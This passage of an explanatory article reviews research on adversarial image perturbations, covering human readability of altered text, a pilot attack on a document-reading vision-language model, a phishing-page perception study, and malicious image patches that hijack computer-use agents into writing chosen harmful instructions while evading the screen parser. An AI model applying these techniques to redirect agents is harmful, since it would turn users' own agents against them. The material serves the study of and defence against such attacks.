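They then surveyed 200 people, who judged whether 12 marked sentences were abusive. On the six sentences the software had got wrong, 94% to 99% of the answers were correct. The researchers had picked short sentences by hand, so the study provides little evidence about long documents. It does show that people can still read text after a large, visible change if the change stays away from the strokes. People understood the sentences, but they may still have found the marks odd.

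Binarisation at a threshold of 128 would erase most of a perturbation disguised as a light grey watermark by turning it white, but one disguised as an accent mark as black as the letters would survive.

### Models that read pages without binarising

Vision-language models can now read whole pages, including tables and layout. Many receive the pages in full colour, so a change of 8 levels in a pixel reaches the model roughly intact. In principle, binarisation no longer protects these models, but the other three difficulties remain.

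An attack can still be hard, as Sun and colleagues found in an August 2026 pilot study of DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model built for reading documents. They kept the pages in 8-bit colour and saved them as high-quality JPEG files before each reading. The attacker could see only the text the model returned, not scores or gradients, and could request at most 181 readings per page. At 8/255, none of the attacks on the nine English pages they completed met their threshold for success.

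The threshold was very strict, though. They measured the similarity between two texts *a* and *b* as

ρ = 2*M* / (|*a*| + |*b*|),

where *M* is the number of characters in matching passages and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the texts. Identical texts score 1. An attack succeeded only if the score fell to 0.05 or less, so that almost nothing of the original reading remained. A page could contain many serious errors and still count as a failure for the attacker.

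One page outside the formal test shows how strict the threshold was. The model got stuck repeating the same passage and returned 27,411 characters instead of 7,775. The similarity was 0.0571, which would still have missed the threshold. The extra length explains part of that low score, because the similarity could not have exceeded 0.44 even if the output had contained the whole original text.

The attempts to make the model write chosen text also failed. On the Chinese pages used for this test, the output did not change in any of the available runs. On another demonstration page, the model left out most of the text but never produced the requested phrase, so it seems much easier to make the model misread a page than to make it write a chosen phrase.

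These results don't settle whether reading in colour gives up useful protection. The attacker had little information and few attempts, and JPEG compression may have erased some of the faint changes. Sun and colleagues describe the pilot as incomplete, and they had not yet measured how much the model's output varies when it reads the same page repeatedly. A more direct test would give an attacker the model's weights and compare the same pages with and without binarisation. Bailey and colleagues' white-box attacks on LLaVA worked at 4/255, so a vision-language model can respond to changes that binarisation would remove, but they did not attack its reading of a printed page.

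### Which changes readers find suspicious

People reading a page pay attention to its wording, so they may notice an attack that leaves odd letters behind more easily than one that alters a larger area elsewhere. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence for this. The researchers took phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords, and altered them in four ways until an automatic detector no longer recognised them. They then showed people screenshots.

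One group of 235 people judged legitimate pages and unaltered phishing pages. A second group of 235 judged legitimate pages and altered phishing pages, one for each kind of change. The second group also saw real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector.

| Phishing page | Judged to be phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| With added pictures, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56% |
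| With typing errors | 85% |
| From the web, missed by a commercial detector | 63% |

A few wrong letters raised far more suspicion than a new background, even though the background changes many more pixels. Of the comments the researchers analysed, 69 of 93 on the pages with typing errors mentioned the errors, but only 3 of 89 on the pages with a new background mentioned the background. Participants may well have seen the new background without finding it suspicious, so the study measures suspicion, not whether people could see the change.

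It is also indirect evidence about adversarial images. Typing errors are edits to the text, not noise in the pixels, and the detector the researchers had fooled examined each page's code, not its appearance. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, which probably made them read more carefully than usual. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who distorts letters until they look misspelt takes a greater risk than one who alters the picture behind them.

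### Screenshots and computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is a program that operates a computer for its user. It takes a screenshot, a vision-language model decides what to do next, and the program clicks or types accordingly. Screens contain a lot of text, but also photographs and wallpaper, which are easier to perturb because they have texture and mid-range colours and an attacker can alter them without damaging any letters. If the model receives the screenshot in colour, the changes also don't have to survive binarisation.

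In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with bounded patches they call malicious image patches. They altered part of a desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, an area covering about one-seventh of the screenshot.

The agent's design imposed further limits. Before the model sees a screenshot, a program called a screen parser finds the text, buttons and pictures, draws numbered boxes round them and describes them in words. The attacker can't control the pixels of those boxes, so the patch had to avoid them. The patch also couldn't change the parser's output, because a new box or description would change what the model received. It had to use whole-number colour values and still work after the agent resized the screenshot.

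While making each patch, the researchers periodically checked the parser's boxes, planning to backtrack if a new box appeared inside the region, but none did. Patches strong enough to redirect the vision-language model did not alter the parser's boxes, so comparing the parser's output before and after would not have exposed the attack.

They tested agents built on Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of models with published weights, in a simulated Windows environment. An attempt succeeded only if the model wrote one exact harmful instruction. The table gives results for models that always chose the likeliest next word and for models that picked among likely words at random. The ranges cover the wallpaper and the social media post, with two different instructions for each.

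| Patch and test | Likeliest word | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Made for one screen, same screen and request | 100% | 100% |
| Made for one screen, new requests | 57% to 100% | 31% to 66% |
| Made for one screen, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Made for many screens, new screens and requests | 100% | 75% to 90% |
| Made for many screens, different parser | 40% to 98% | 24% to 71% |

Training on many screens turned complete failure on new screens into reliable success. The icons or neighbouring posts changed on these new screens, but nothing covered the wallpaper patch, and the altered post always came first in the feed. Bailey and colleagues had found that a patch needs far more area when its position varies, so these success rates may not hold for a post further down the page.

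The patches also succeeded less often when the agent took several steps of its own before reaching the social media site. On new screens, when the model always chose the likeliest next word, they worked in 42% of attempts for one instruction and 67% for the other. By the time the agent reached the site, the model's input included a record of its earlier actions, which had not been part of the training.

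Aichberger and colleagues describe the patches as looking benign to the human eye. This is a weaker claim than saying the patches are invisible, but it is more relevant to someone scrolling past a post. However, the researchers faded the wallpaper patch towards its corners to reduce visible artefacts, which suggests that an unfaded patch would have been noticeable. Redgrave and Czajka's results at 8/255 show that limiting the change to each pixel doesn't guarantee that people will miss it.

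The need for access to the model limited the attack most. The researchers trained one patch on three Llama models together, and it worked on them in at least nine out of ten attempts. It failed on a fourth model from the same family, even though that model was the same size as one of the three. An attacker would therefore need to know which model an agent uses and have its weights, which is much easier for models that anyone can download.
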